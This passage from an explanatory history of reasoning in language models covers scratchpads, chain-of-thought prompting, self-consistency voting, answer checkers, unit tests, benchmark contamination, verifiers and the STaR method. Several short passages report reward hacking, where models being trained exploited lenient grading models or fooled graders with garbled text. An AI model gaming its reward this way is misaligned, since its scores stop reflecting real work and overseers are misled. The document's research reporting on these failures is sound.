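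With the two further datasets, which included about 670,000 traces of people's submissions to coding contests and similar exercises, the best model reproduced almost 42% of traces exactly. The comparison with direct answers is less clean here because no direct model had the same additional data. The 26.5% score on artificial programs depends on a relaxed scoring rule, which the researchers needed to get a result much above zero because the model kept using the wrong name for the final variable.

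Two rows of the table involve no training. The model saw a few examples with the steps written out and then continued in the same way. This was essentially chain-of-thought prompting, tested before the January 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. That paper and the scratchpad paper share an author, Maarten Bosma of Google Research, and differ mainly in the kind of steps they used. A scratchpad followed a known algorithm in a rigid format, and a researcher or an interpreter could produce the correct version mechanically. Wei and colleagues used loose explanations in ordinary English for problems without a readily available algorithm.

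The scratchpad's rigidity also makes it different from a reasoning model. A model that writes out the school method never has to choose an approach or give one up. The scratchpad was also limited in length. The Python model could write at most 512 tokens, and the researchers left out every test program with a longer trace. They expected the technique to need models that could handle much longer texts.

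### Three ideas with three dates

Varying the amount of computation is the oldest of the three ideas. It can reasonably be dated to Graves's 2016 paper, although Graves credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with networks that had a halting neuron in 2012, but no way to train the stopping time directly. The idea does not depend on language, and it has continued to develop separately. A 2025 paper by Geiping and colleagues, listed in the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, presents a technique called recurrent depth as a way to use more test-time compute for "latent" reasoning, which happens inside the network instead of in text. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, which works outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

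The idea of doing computation in written language dates from 2017, if a single work has to be chosen, but Ling and colleagues did not describe their work that way. They valued rationales because these made the search for programs easier and the answers easier to interpret. Nye and colleagues made the connection to computation explicit when they listed adaptive computation time as the first advantage of a scratchpad. The players made their discovery between the two, in 2020. It depended on a model that did not exist in 2017, and it was about what such a model could already do when asked.

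The third idea, using rewards to train a model to write out its steps, came last. Ling and colleagues and Nye and colleagues both trained their models to imitate correct steps, which had to be supplied. At the end of their paper, Nye and colleagues suggested that a model could instead learn to use the scratchpad through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer that shrank as the number of scratchpad tokens grew. Like Graves's ponder cost, the shrinking reward would have penalized extra computation, measured in written tokens instead of hidden updates. Nye and colleagues proposed this in November 2021 but did not test it.

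## What did the 2022 prompting papers show?

In three papers from 2022, researchers at Google and the University of Tokyo changed only how they prompted existing language models and counted the correct answers. AI Dungeon players had never counted them. Today's leading models solve nearly all of these school problems, and developers have moved on to much harder tests.

### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues ran the cafeteria comparison on whole sets of test problems. Their ordinary prompt included eight example problems with only their answers, and their chain-of-thought prompt added the steps.

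The best-known result comes from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. PaLM solved 17.9% of them with the ordinary prompt and 56.9% when the prompt's eight examples included reasoning steps. The score rose to 58.6% when a separate program redid the arithmetic in PaLM's steps. The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on about 7,500 solved problems and combined with a verifier, a second model that judged its solutions.

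The PaLM result was not in the original January 2022 paper. According to the paper's version notes, the first version tested only LaMDA, an older Google model with up to 137 billion parameters, and the second added PaLM, which Google described in April. In the final version, chain-of-thought prompting raises LaMDA's GSM8K score from 6.5% to 14.3%, far below the 33% that the fine-tuned GPT-3 reached without a verifier. LaMDA gained more on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems, where its score rose from 7.6% to 44.9%. If PaLM's result counts as the first convincing demonstration, the interval before o1 was about two years and five months, rather than two years and seven months.

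Including reasoning steps in the prompt helped little when a model already did well or a problem needed only one step. PaLM scored 94.1% on a set of one-step problems with or without those steps in the prompt.

### Which part of the text mattered

The longer prompt differed from the ordinary one in several ways, so Wei and colleagues tested some of them separately. An early version of the paper gives these GSM8K scores for both models, within a point of the final figures:

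| What each example contained | LaMDA 137B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.8% | 56.5% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.7% | 21.7% |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.0% | 17.7% |
| Answer, then steps | 5.9% | 18.0% |

The dots gave the model extra tokens with no content, one for each character in the problem's equation, but they didn't help. Putting the steps after the answer tested whether worked solutions only remind a model of relevant knowledge. The prompt contained the same explanations, but the model had to answer before writing any of its own, and the gain disappeared.

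Equations alone did help on easier problems. On the ASDiv problem set, they raised LaMDA's score from 40.1% to 45.9%, almost as much as full sentences did. GSM8K problems are harder to turn into a single equation. In one of them, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of the points, and then miscalculated the result as 6. The expression equals 9, which is the right answer only by coincidence. With full sentences, LaMDA found 5 points for the second period and added them to the first 4.

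The gain held when different people wrote the examples. Two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%. With examples taken from GSM8K's own training set, it scored just under 13%. Wording mattered more on other tasks. On a test about whether a coin still shows heads after several people flip it or leave it alone, LaMDA's score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who had written the steps. For reversing a list of five items, two researchers could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

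Wei and colleagues also read 100 chains of thought that LaMDA wrote for GSM8K problems. 49 of the 50 that ended in the right answer were logically sound. Among the 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% had only a small error, such as a wrong multiplication or one missing step. The rest had serious errors, mostly in understanding the question.

### One sentence in place of the examples

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after each question and let the model write. They then fed the question and the model's text back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that a program could extract the answer.

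The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. With the general instruction, it solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems, up from 17.7%, and its GSM8K score went up from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight solved examples without steps raised the GSM8K score to only 15.6%, while eight examples with steps raised it the most, to 48.7%.

Some of the other gains come partly from the answer format. On the coin test, the score rose from 12.8% to 91.4%. Guessing would get about half right, so the initial score was presumably low because the model failed to answer in the expected form. With a plainer closing phrase, the score without steps was 53.8%. The same change moved the GSM8K baseline by only about two points, so the gain there is more trustworthy.

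Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step" scored highest. The wording that Reynolds and McDonell had suggested in 2021, about splitting the problem into steps, scored 72.2%, so their advice was good even though they had not measured its effect. "Let's think" alone got 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, close to the result with no phrase. The winning phrase's score on MultiArith may be slightly inflated, because it was chosen as the best of 16 on that same test.

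The instruction did not help on common-sense questions. One question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the options included "house" and the expected answer, "child's room". The model wrote that the car would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and therefore answered "house".

### Taking a vote

A single chain of thought can go wrong at any step. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (March 2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had a model write 40 chains for the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most common final answer. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised LaMDA's GSM8K score from 17.1% to 27.7% and, in a later version of the paper, PaLM's from 56.5% to 74.4%.

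One example problem in the papers was to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, with the first stop after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When PaLM always chose the most probable token, it calculated 60 − 20 = 40 and left out the last 15 miles. In one of the sampled chains, it calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25.

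The vote can be right even when most chains are wrong, because the correct answer only has to be more common than any other answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of the chains reach the correct answer, 25, and the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong answers. A single chain is wrong more often than right. Among 40 chains, however, the correct answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong answer about 4, so the vote is right about 99% of the time.

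Now suppose 40% of the chains still reach 25, but 50% make the same mistake and arrive at 40. With 40 chains, the expected vote is 16 to 20, and the chance of a correct result is about 25%, down from 40% with one chain. Adding more chains lowers it further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can succeed when only 30% of chains are correct, provided the wrong answers are spread out, but it also says that accuracy generally rises steadily as chains are added. Accuracy does so only on questions where the correct answer is the most common one.

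Voting also cannot produce an answer that no chain reaches. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words, whether it used one chain or 40.

Wang and colleagues tried giving more weight to chains that the model rated as more probable, but the best version scored 74.1%, no better than a simple count of answers. The model gave sound and unsound chains similar probabilities, which helps explain why other researchers had trained separate verifiers. Agreement between chains was a better guide to correctness, since answers with a larger share of the votes were more often right. Voting took up to 40 times as much computation per question, although five or ten chains brought most of the gain.

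### Small models got worse

The benefit of writing out steps depended strongly on the size of the model. These are the GSM8K scores from the final version of the paper by Wei and colleagues, where GPT-3 stands for the versions that follow instructions:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
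| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and sometimes never reached an answer. Larger models made fewer mistakes. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. PaLM with 62 billion parameters multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. With 540 billion, it converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8.

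Kojima and colleagues found the same dependence on model size without any examples in the prompt. Voting also helped small models less, raising arithmetic scores by about 3 to 7 points for UL2, compared with 9 to 24 for LaMDA.

Researchers often say that chain-of-thought prompting starts to help at about 100 billion parameters, but this is only a rough rule. Chain-of-thought prompting tripled the GSM8K score of PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version, and it raised the 8-billion version's score on the easier MultiArith from 4.2% to 15.8%. The threshold also doesn't apply to models fine-tuned to write out steps. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that a scratchpad helped a model with 40 million parameters add eight-digit numbers after researchers fine-tuned it to use one.

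The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had about 1.5 billion parameters. Anyone who had tried chain-of-thought prompts on a model of that size would probably have seen no gain, or a loss, and had little reason to continue.

### A sudden jump or an effect of the scoring?

Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed chain-of-thought prompting as an example, with a threshold of about 10²³ arithmetic operations during training.

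Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attributed such jumps to the researcher's choice of measure. GSM8K gives credit only for a correct final answer. If a model must get all five steps of a problem right, and its accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its share of correct answers rises from about 3% to 17% to 59%. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a late, steep climb in the score. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers scored addition problems by correct digits instead of fully correct sums, the jump became a gradual rise.

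Wei, Tay and colleagues had already judged this explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long, error-free answer. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and sorted them by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On GSM8K with worked steps in the prompt, models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. On two sets of exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option. They did not repeat that check on GSM8K, so the question remains open for chain-of-thought prompting.

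*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers further evidence that sudden jumps in ability are not purely a measurement effect. It compares models trained on addition that differ only in the random numbers used in training, and finds that their results fall into separate clusters even under a continuous measure. A jump could therefore partly reflect whether a training run happened to succeed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

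The dispute is about the shape of the curve and whether anyone could have predicted it. A smoother measure would have shown earlier that the reasoning steps were improving, but it would not have made the prompts useful on a small model in 2022. Du and colleagues do change the meaning of the threshold. If the threshold is a level of loss, a smaller model trained on more text can also cross it, and 100 billion parameters was only the size needed with the training methods of the time.

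### The weights stayed the same

None of these experiments changed a model's weights, so the papers showed that models could already do more than ordinary prompts had elicited. As Wei and colleagues put it, standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

It is less clear how the models had acquired the ability. OpenAI had not published the full training data of text-davinci-002, and Kojima and colleagues acknowledged that this limited their conclusions. They considered simple memorisation unlikely, because the original GPT-3 and PaLM also improved.

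The gains from prompting required very large models, which were expensive to run, and voting multiplied that expense. Wang and colleagues proposed fine-tuning models on the chains that won the vote, so that a model could give the better answer in a single attempt. Wei and colleagues similarly suggested that text written by models could replace costly human solutions in fine-tuning.

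## Where did problems with checkable answers come from?

Wei and colleagues needed only eight worked problems for their prompts, but reinforcement learning needs thousands of problems and a program that can mark any attempt at them, because people could not mark the attempts fast enough. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 problems at a time, with eight attempts at each, so every round of training produced 8,192 solutions to mark.

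A problem is useful for training only while the model solves it on some attempts and fails on others. The usual training method compares attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when they are all right or all wrong. As the model improves, it gets the easy problems right every time, and the developer has to find harder ones. For a similar reason, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) left out problems that DeepSeek-R1 could answer in fewer than 2,000 tokens.

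### Marking a mathematics answer

A checker for mathematics usually ignores the working and compares the final answer in the model's text with a stored one. MATH, a collection of problems from American school competitions, set the pattern for this approach. As Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, each final answer goes inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it, so a program can find it in a text of any length. When comparing answers, the program ignores spaces and missing units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order.

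No list of rules covers everything. In an example from Huang and colleagues, two acute angles α and β satisfy sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and the question asks for β. It follows that cos α = 2√5/5 and cos(α − β) = 3√10/10. Since β is α minus (α − β),

sin β = sin α cos(α − β) − cos α sin(α − β) = √2/2,

so β is 45°. The model answered 45°, but the stored answer was π/4, the same angle in radians, and the checker marked the model wrong. In training, this correct solution would have earned a reward of 0. If other attempts at the problem had ended in π/4, training would have made this one less probable.

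Checkers of this kind rarely accept a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on the output of a strong reasoning model, and about 99% or more of the answers they accepted were correct. Rejecting correct answers was the bigger problem. The simplest checker, which mainly compares text, rejected 14% of them on average, and the two that also interpret mathematical notation rejected 7% to 8%. On the hardest of the four problem sets, the rates rose to 22% for the simplest checker and 12% to 14% for the other two.

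*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38.5% of the answers another checker had marked wrong were correct. This figure is much higher than the 14% partly because it is a share of rejected answers rather than of correct ones. The most common cause was that the model's answer or the stored one contained ordinary words. Early in one training run, the checker found no correct attempt at half of the problems, when the true share was about 35%. For the other 15% or so, it rejected every correct attempt, so the model missed a chance to learn from those problems.

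A language model can recognise more equivalent answers than a list of rules can. Huang and colleagues used one during training to recheck every answer that the rules rejected, and the average score of the model being trained rose from 55.0% to 57.3% on six mathematics tests. When they instead used a grading model fine-tuned to judge answers more accurately, the score was lower, at 55.6%, because training had started to favour wrong answers that the grader accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking. In separate tests, garbled text or empty characters could fool graders that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

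### Marking a program

Two correct programs can look completely different, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to check it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did. They marked programs with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The paper introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

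One HumanEval problem asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, in ascending order and without repeats. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reprints a solution by ChatGPT that sorts the shared elements but then converts the result into a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. For the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the function still correctly returns [2, 3], but only because the numbers 0 to 7 happen to come out of a small set in ascending order in the standard version of Python. If both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

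The original tests did not include such a case, so the faulty program passed them all and would have earned a reward of 1 in training. One more test, covering that case, would have changed the reward to 0. Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold and ran 26 models on them. The share of problems that a model solved in at least one of several attempts fell by as much as 28.9%.

Published estimates of how often tests accept wrong programs can differ widely. For APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) put the rate below 1%, while *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) put it at 60%. The two groups divided by different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues looked at almost 900 problems that had only two tests each. A model passed the tests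 on 12 of them, and 8 of the passing programs were wrong. They divided those 8 by all of the almost 900 problems, including the ones the model had failed. Li and colleagues examined 50 accepted programs by hand and reported the share that were wrong. Their measure matters more for training, because every accepted program earns a reward. By that measure, the first group's count also gives a rate of about two thirds.

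Proofs need a different kind of checker because they have no final answer to compare. In a formal language such as Metamath, each line of a proof must follow from earlier lines by fixed rules, and a program can confirm that it does. The program needs no stored solution and can accept a proof that nobody has seen. However, somebody first has to state the problem in the formal language, and translating advanced mathematics by hand is very slow. The program also can't verify that the translation matches the original problem.

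### From tests to training sets

The main collections range in size from 164 problems to about 860,000:

| Collection | Year | Problems | Origin | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 2017 | About 101,000 | Exam websites and crowd workers | Letter of the chosen option |
| MATH | 2021 | 12,500 | American school competitions | Boxed answer |
| APPS | 2021 | 10,000 | Programming websites | Output on tests |
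| HumanEval | 2021 | 164 | Written by hand for the test | Output on tests |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 8,500 | Written by hired workers | Final number |
| CodeContests | 2022 | 13,610 | Programming competitions | Output on tests |
| NuminaMath | 2024 | About 860,000 | Nine sources, including Chinese school exams | Boxed answer, where there is one |
| Big-Math | 2025 | 251,122 | Filtered from earlier collections | Final answer |

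AQuA is the collection of problems used in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. Ling and colleagues took 34,202 problems from websites that prepare students for graduate admission exams, then paid crowd workers to write 70,318 similar ones. Some workers changed little more than the numbers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) criticised AQuA for repetitive templates and poor quality control. A later project corrected part of AQuA, but about 30% of that part still had inconsistencies.

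For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues had people write every problem from scratch. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets six. The researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors. They used the problems to study why large models failed at multi-step arithmetic and to train a verifier. They noted that some solutions with faulty reasoning still counted as correct.

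MATH was also meant to show what models could not do. The models Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 solved 3.0% to 6.9% of the problems. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

All of these early collections except HumanEval had a small training portion, meant mainly to give models solutions to imitate. NuminaMath, from 2024, was far larger and also included written solutions. In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) called the lack of suitable problems a significant bottleneck for research on reinforcement learning and set out to build a collection specifically for it.

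Big-Math started with 643,374 problems from NuminaMath and other sources and ended with 251,122, including 47,010 multiple-choice questions rewritten to need a full answer. A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question 25% to 50% of the time and earn a reward without solving anything. Filters flagged about 117,000 multiple-choice questions, 88,000 questions with several parts, and 40,500 that asked for proofs. To catch wrong stored answers, the researchers had one language model attempt most of the remaining problems 64 times and a larger one attempt some of them 5 to 8 times. They kept a problem if any attempt matched the stored answer. This probably also removed some problems that had correct answers but were too hard for both models.

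*AceReason-Nemotron* describes a stricter filter. NuminaMath contained errors from scanning and from converting web pages, so DeepSeek-R1 attempted each problem up to eight times. A problem stayed only if the most common answer matched the stored one. About 49,000 problems from NuminaMath and another large collection remained.

### When the test is in the training data

A model that has trained on a test's problems may remember the answers, so its score overstates its ability. Researchers call this contamination. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because their model had learned from GitHub, a code-sharing site that contained solutions to existing problems. More than ten public projects there had solutions to problems from Codeforces, a competition site that APPS also drew on. Li and colleagues instead split CodeContests by date, so that all the training data was public by 14 July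 2021 and the test problems appeared after 21 September.

The MATH dataset originally had 5,000 test problems. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues deliberately moved 4,500 of them into the training set, and Albalak and colleagues used the same split. A model trained on the larger set can be fairly tested only on the remaining 500.

Copies also spread between collections. Albalak and colleagues used exact text matching and found 3,875 duplicated problems from GSM8K, mostly shared with Orca-Math, a collection of school problems written by a language model. These came from GSM8K's training portion, so they did not contaminate its test, but test problems can spread in the same way. *AceReason-Nemotron* removed problems that shared nine consecutive words with common tests. Neither method reliably catches a copied problem whose names and numbers have been changed.

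Developers can also train a model for a particular test without copying any of it. For *TinyGSM* (2023), GPT-3.5 wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in Python. Fine-tuning on them raised the GSM8K score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%. The model improved at this kind of problem, but the higher score is weaker evidence that it can reason in general.

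### Environments, synthetic problems and open-ended work

By 2025, developers wanted checkable tasks that resembled work more than exams. A reinforcement learning environment combines a task with software that the model can operate and a program that scores the result. For a programming task, it might contain a copy of a real project, editing tools and a set of hidden tests. For an office task, it might contain a mock shopping site, and the scoring program would check whether the right order had gone through. Part of this setup was already in use in 2021, when Chen and colleagues ran HumanEval solutions in an isolated system so that faulty or malicious code could do no damage.

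By late 2025, start-ups such as Mechanize were building environments to sell to AI developers, and the company Prime Intellect had opened a public hub for sharing them. Each new type of task needs its own checker, and a checker that looks reasonable can easily reward a mistake, as the HumanEval example shows.

Computers can also produce the problems. Along with MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues released about 5 million exercises generated by 100 hand-written scripts. Each script works out the answer as it creates an exercise, so the answers are reliable, but all of its exercises are the same type. Language models write more varied problems, but someone then has to determine the correct answers. Albalak and colleagues kept 83,215 of Orca-Math's 153,314 problems and left out two other synthetic sets because nobody had assessed their quality separately. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) used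 NuminaMath, Big-Math and synthetic mathematics problems from Nemotron-CrossThink.

Generated tests have been especially useful for code. Li and colleagues made small random changes to existing test inputs and kept a new input only if 30 correct programs gave the same output for it. Adding these tests and removing problems that still had too few reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. The share was still 46% if accepted programs that were too slow for the competition's time limits also counted as failures.

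Answers are harder to check outside mathematics and code. On a set of questions from fields such as physics and finance, the three rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. The researchers then trained a model on this set and evaluated it on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The model scored 36.4% before training, 41.4% after training with rules alone, and 45.0% when a grading model also reviewed the answers the rules rejected. With another grading model, which the trained model exploited through reward hacking, it scored 35.9%, slightly lower than before training.

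Unlike those questions, a legal memo or an essay has no correct answer to check against, so developers have tried giving a grading model a list of specific criteria, called a rubric, and basing the reward on how many the text meets. This breaks one vague judgement into several narrower ones, but a model still makes each of them, so reward hacking remains a risk.

### Does data set the pace?

Some writers argue that progress in AI depends mainly on the arrival of new data. In 2016, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross made this case in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, using six well-publicised advances:

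| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (1994) | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory (1997) | 14 | 6 |
| Google's translation of Arabic and Chinese (2005) | 17 | 0 |
| Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's recognition of objects in images (2014) | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's player of Atari games (2015) | 23 | 2 |

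On average, breakthroughs came about 18 years after their algorithms were proposed and just under 3 years after their datasets became available. Wissner-Gross concluded that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often already exist in the literature, and that developing good datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

Six cases chosen for their publicity are weak evidence for this. They include no dataset that sat unused for decades and no algorithm that succeeded quickly. The two columns are also dated differently. The algorithm's date is usually that of its first version, even though the winning system used a later variant, while the dataset's date is that of the exact collection or edition used. GoogLeNet's 25 years, for example, start with the first proposal of convolutional networks, so they include decades of improvements. People may also have built some datasets because algorithms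 and computers had become good enough to use them, which would explain a short gap afterward.

Algorithms can also keep improving results on the same data. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* examined about a hundred models that classify images from ImageNet, the dataset in the GoogLeNet example. It estimated that every nine months, better algorithms contributed the equivalent of doubling computing power. This counts against the idea that data alone sets the pace after the first breakthrough, though ImageNet may have made that breakthrough possible.

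The researcher Jack Morris applied the argument to reasoning models in a 2025 Freethink essay, *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He matches each of four breakthroughs with a new source of data. Deep networks learned from ImageNet, transformers from web text, chatbots from human ratings, and reasoning models from what he calls verifiers, such as calculators and code compilers. He argues that the underlying methods were old, since the type of reinforcement learning involved goes back to 1992. He expected researchers to compete in 2025 and 2026 to "find, categorize, and verify everything that might be verified". The growth of the market for environments fits that prediction.

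A checker only marks what a model writes, though, so it provides nothing to learn from until the model can solve some of the problems. The supply of useful data so depends on how good the model is as well as on the number of problems. ImageNet, by contrast, contained its labelled pictures before anyone trained a model on them.

The dates for reasoning models can support either side, depending on which algorithm is counted. OpenAI released o1 about three and a half years after MATH and three years after GSM8K, close to Wissner-Gross's average for datasets. If the algorithm is the reinforcement learning of 1992, o1 came 32 years after it, and data looks like the limit. If the algorithm is chain-of-thought prompting, from January 2022, it is newer than both datasets, and the algorithm looks like the limit. OpenAI has not published the problems it used for o1, so nobody outside the company can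 say whether it had to wait for them.

Researchers already had several thousand checkable problems in 2021, and later experiments suggest that a modest number would have been enough to start. Huang and colleagues raised their base model's average on six tests from 41.0% to 55.0% using reinforcement learning with a large collection of problems and a rule-based checker. An earlier project had brought the same base model to 53.2% with a training set a tenth of the size. The projects differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the smaller set appears to have given most of the gain.

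Researchers in 2021 had checkable problems but no model that could make much use of them. When Hendrycks and colleagues had models write a solution before the answer, accuracy on MATH fell. They estimated that reaching 40% through size alone would take a model with about 10³⁵ parameters, and called for new algorithms. The base model in the 2025 experiments had 7 billion parameters and scored 64.6% on the 500-problem version of MATH before any reinforcement learning. Some of that score may come from contamination, and much of it probably comes from more and better pre-training text, so a lack of data in a broader sense may still have caused the delay. A shortage of checkable problems is a less convincing explanation, though it could matter more for kinds of work that, unlike mathematics and programming, had no large collections of them.

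## How did researchers train models to reason before o1?

Researchers began training models on checkable problems before chain-of-thought prompting was introduced. OpenAI published a way to train a model to judge solutions in October 2021, three months before the chain-of-thought paper by Wei and colleagues. About two months after that paper, a group from Stanford and Google published a way to train a model on its own chains of thought. By August 2024, researchers had tried most of the ingredients of a reasoning model, but usually one at a time, and on small models or for only a few rounds of training.

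### Picking the best of many solutions

Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier on the assumption that judging a solution is usually easier than writing one. They trained it in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model, the generator, on GSM8K's human-written solutions, going through them only twice.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one by whether its final answer was right.
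3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels.

For a new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest. The researchers kept the generator's training short because longer training made its solutions too similar, which left the verifier less to choose from.

A generator and a verifier with 6 billion parameters each slightly outscored a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that gave a single answer to each problem. In one example the researchers chose, the problem was to find how much food three German Shepherds and two bulldogs eat in a week if each German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms a day and each bulldog eats 3. The large model did not account for the number of dogs and answered 56. The verifier selected a solution from the small model with the correct answer, 147.

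The score rose until the small model generated about 400 solutions per problem, then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. The method also did not improve the generator, so every new question required another 100 solutions.

### Training a model on its own correct chains

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the generator itself. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs many questions with known answers but only about ten worked examples. In each round, the model uses the examples to write a chain of thought and an answer for every question. A program keeps the chains that end in the right answer, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on them. The fine-tuned model then writes the chains for the next round.

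This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because it learns nothing from its failures. The researchers gave the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and asked for a chain of reasoning leading to it. For a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, "grocery cart" was marked as correct, so the model only had to explain why a cart fits. If the new chain reached the right answer, the researchers added it to the training data without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.

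The loop approximates policy-gradient learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. As before, *x* is the question, *z* a chain and *y* an answer. The reward *r*(*y*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

*J* = Σ P(*z*, *y* | *x*) × *r*(*y*),

where the sum runs over all chains and answers. The gradient ∇*J* is the direction in which to change the weights to raise *J* fastest. Since ∇P equals P × ∇log P,

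∇*J* = Σ P(*z*, *y* | *x*) × *r*(*y*) × ∇log P(*z*, *y* | *x*).

This is an average over the model's own attempts, so sampling can estimate it. Wrong attempts have a reward of 0, so they drop out of the average, which is the filtering step. For a correct attempt, ∇log P is the direction ordinary fine-tuning on that text would follow. STaR departs from the formula by taking only the model's most probable chain for each question and by making many updates on the same batch of chains. The hinted chains depart further because the model has already seen the answer when it writes them.

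Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, because its weights and training code were public and it was just large enough to write usable chains of thought. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, and 72.5% with STaR. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, STaR raised the score only from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hints hardly helped.

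The older GPT-2 solved too few problems for the loop to start, even on arithmetic. The filter also keeps flawed chains that reach the right answer by chance, which happens easily when a question has only five options. Sampling more varied chains let more of these through. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main baseline, reports that such training often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right.

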